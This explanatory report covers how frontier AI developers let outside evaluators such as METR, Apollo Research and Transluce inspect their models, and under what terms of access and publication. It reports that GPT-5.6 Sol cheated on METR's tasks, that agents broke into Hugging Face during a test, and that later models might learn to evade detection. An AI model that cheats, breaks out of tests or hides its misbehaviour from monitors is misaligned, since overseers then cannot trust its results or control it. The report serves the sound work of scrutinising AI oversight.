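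METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran into a different limit in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. But the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If METR excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

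METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour, since a company that catches cheating would probably also catch something worse. But METR said it could become *more* worried if later models misbehaved much less. Those models might have improved, or training might have taught them to avoid detection, and a behavioural audit would give the same clean result either way. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would want to know what the training rewarded and what the company's monitors recorded. Probes might help, but they raised false alarms in the sandbagging game and did badly on unfamiliar kinds of lies. METR concluded that ordinary testing before release cannot settle the matter.

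Readers of an audit also need to know how deep it went. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues at AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At higher levels, the auditor sees more non-public information, examines more of the company and relies less on its word. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper proposes AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, so a dangerous model could still be audited at one of the higher levels.

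GovAI's recommendations are closer to the upper end of that scale. It wants continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. It wants developers to start with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended).

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

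The Hugging Face incident is also a test of how terms of access affect what investigators can find out. Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. They had six days to investigate seven questions agreed with OpenAI, and they could not query the main model involved.

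At eight hours a day, that is 144 hours of work. The auditors in the sandbagging game had 160 hours for their first phase, and classified one model in five correctly. METR's investigators had an easier start, because they knew something had gone wrong and could study what the agents had done and written. But about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, which left roughly seven minutes per agent. The investigators had to sample, search or use software for much of the reading.

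The ban on queries probably limited METR more than the shortage of time did. METR found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test scored them, rather than by stealing the answers. This is a causal claim, and reading records is a weak way to establish one. Karvonen and colleagues used a better method. They renamed a function's parameters, and Gemma's error almost disappeared. With access to OpenAI's model, an investigator could have rerun the task with the scoring rules stated at the start. If far fewer agents had then joined the break-in, the result would have strongly supported METR's explanation. Without such a test, the explanation remains a sensible interpretation of the agents' written reasoning, which may omit their actual motives.

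A fixed list of questions also has a drawback, because investigators who notice something odd partway through can follow it up only if it fits a question already on the list or the host agrees to add one.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for these limits, since rerunning a model that has just broken out of a test requires care. Speed was also valuable because it gave the public an outside account of the incident within weeks, and METR called that account "brief" in its title. Still, the company under investigation had a say in the questions and controlled the experiments, which would be unusual in a plane crash investigation.

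### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

METR had already tried a lighter form of embedding. It spent a month assessing the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their reasoning text.

Bigger promises followed in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and urged other developers to do the same. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

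Anthropic's arrangement with METR came first. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

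OpenAI divided the work more, giving each of four outside groups a separate subject. It named the groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in reading models' internals.

| Host | Evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Team and period |
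|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, ongoing |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people, four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, and later probably the monitoring of agents | The first phase covers that one run |
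| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | On-site staff, six weeks from early December |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers |

Transluce's six-week engagement looks closest to AAL-1 on AVERI's scale, though it includes more internal material than a test of the finished model would. METR's work at Anthropic is continuous, like audits at the highest level, but it still depends on Anthropic to be open about what exists. Nobody has yet built an audit of a frontier developer that would be reliable if the developer were determined to deceive the auditors.

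METR is fairly free to choose what it investigates in its first OpenAI project, which examines the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run, sample saved versions of the model, and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. This is clearly more access than in August, when METR could not query the main model at all. But this phase does not cover problems in other runs.

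Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward attempts to subvert the developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such attempts, that models have made none during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the access as "scoped", meaning that it depends on the subject. The design follows *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, as auditors do in other high-stakes industries.

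This helps keep an assessment focused, because a claim gives the evaluator something definite to refute. But some of the four claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. A single clear case would disprove the claim that models have never attempted subversion in internal use. A random sample of a few thousand sessions could not confirm it, because the sample would probably miss problems as rare as those Anthropic found in its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. To support the claim, Apollo Research would have to search all the sessions with software and then find out how often the software misses something. An assessment built on claims can also overlook dangers that the company's claims don't cover.

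Transluce has less freedom. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will review selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough). They may also run some tests of their own. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

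**Talking to staff.** Altman's pledge and these agreements differ most on evaluators' access to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

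Von Arx says this matters because employees "tell you what you're missing." An evaluator can request a document only if they suspect it exists. Facebook's data scientists knew about the angry reaction long before the public did, and an auditor who could have asked them informally would not have needed a leak. Employees are also less likely to mention a problem to an outsider if a company representative has to join the conversation first.

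OpenAI answers that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, adds that the company is opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. These points are fair for a pilot, but the evaluators still do not have employee-level access. The published terms support Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI deserves credit for letting in strong evaluators when nobody forced it to, but has still not done what Altman promised.

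### Rights to publish and redact

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators at the time. Evaluators needed written approval before they published anything, and OpenAI's confidential information included the contract terms and whatever evaluators learned from an unreleased model. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications teams still had to approve the report. METR said that it had not changed its conclusions because of their review, but warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

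Under the November agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce controls its own text and can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its findings.

Anthropic offers METR similar terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto publication but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. These categories include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified.

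METR published its first reports from inside Anthropic three weeks after the announcement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In the earlier four-company pilot, METR had reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

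The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what such access can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's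 best estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Neither prompting the model nor probing its internals could have revealed this discrepancy, because it was between two documents.

The public still has to trust METR about most of the evidence. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers thought much of it had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have read it differently. By contrast, a sceptic can repeat the sock-puppet audits of TikTok by opening new accounts. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A company could partly solve the problem by letting in a second team to see the same evidence and report separately.

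Some of OpenAI's restrictions on Transluce are harder to defend than redaction. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. Internal use is the main reason for embedding evaluators, yet the public will learn nothing specific about it. Transluce's complete findings will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

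Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it by other means. It can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and from mistakes by staff who know only part of the story. It also means that the public may never learn of a true and damaging remark if no documents support it.

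*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers have long accepted such delays for software flaws, because an attacker could exploit a flaw the day it became public. That reasoning does not apply to a finding that nobody had been reading a monitoring system's alerts. If the company starts reading them during the delay, the published report may present the failure as a past problem.

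### Can a guest be independent?

Critics object that an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation cannot hold that company to account. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to do so. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside.

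Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges is right that the comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is. A bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR has no power to make Anthropic change anything. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

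METR's conduct so far suggests that it won't simply endorse its host. Within three weeks it had published a partial disagreement with Anthropic about a warning threshold, and NPR reports that its findings on acceleration prompted calls for new regulation. This influence is real but limited. Anthropic could also tolerate these conclusions, since METR agreed that the risk was low. The harder test will come when an evaluator inside a company concludes that a model the company is about to release is dangerous.

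Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. It hopes for broader access in early 2027, on terms the two sides have yet to settle. An evaluator in that position has a reason to be tactful about the pilot, even if nobody at OpenAI mentions the next contract.

Goodfire is better described as a specialist helping OpenAI with training than as a check on the people who run it. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars. O'Neil's warning about auditors who earn money from repairs also applies here. Still, the work may make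 OpenAI's models safer, and few outsiders have had a chance to inspect the internals of a frontier model during training.

The fullest attempt to say what independence requires is an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. It sets five conditions:

- evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings
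- the company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report disagreements
- evaluators can publish their methods, terms and findings and speak freely to the board, with redactions limited in time and purpose
- the company cannot retaliate against them, and their funding would survive an unflattering report
- their access matches that of senior employees who assess the same risks, including candid private conversations with staff

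Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to meeting the last condition than OpenAI's, which fails it on conversations and Slack. OpenAI does well on variety, with four organisations to Anthropic's three. Its ban on publishing results about internal models breaks the openness condition, because the letter allows redactions to protect specific interests but not the exclusion of a whole class of models. Funding is the least settled of the five conditions. A grant-funded group can survive the loss of one host, but the letter requires more, and no fund yet exists that would pay evaluators regardless of their findings.

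Some signatories work for organisations that want this access, including Transluce and METR, so the letter is partly a negotiating position. Its conditions may still be reasonable, since most of them resemble the ones financial auditors work under.

The companies' main reason for holding back is that some of what evaluators see could help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's examples are information about computing power and training. The argument is strong for the most sensitive details, because a published training method cannot be recalled, but it supports limits on what evaluators publish much better than limits on what they see. OpenAI can reasonably redact a quotation from Slack, for example, but that is no reason to keep a vetted evaluator from reading the message. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators improves security, since the company can give them deep access under stronger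 controls than it could apply to people working elsewhere. An evaluator who reads Slack on a company laptop in a company office poses no greater risk than a new employee.

### What the law requires

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. The EU's AI Act comes closest to making such access compulsory. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if it lacks the information to judge whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk at EU level. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

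That wording is broad enough to include white-box access. But the right belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so METR or a university could not invoke it. The act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer keeps for internal use.

The act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models. They can skip this if a model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta declined. An evaluation under the code can be an ordinary test before release, and evaluators do not have to work inside the developer's office.

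Two American state laws require AI developers to disclose safety information, but neither entitles an outside evaluator to enter a company or question its staff. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

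The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in August 2026, which gives OpenAI additional duties in Europe from December, four months after the Commission notified it. These include the yearly independent audit and the data-access rules that already apply to the largest platforms. Researchers may be able to use the data-access rules to study what ChatGPT tells European voters or teenagers. But these duties concern the service OpenAI offers to the public, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test.
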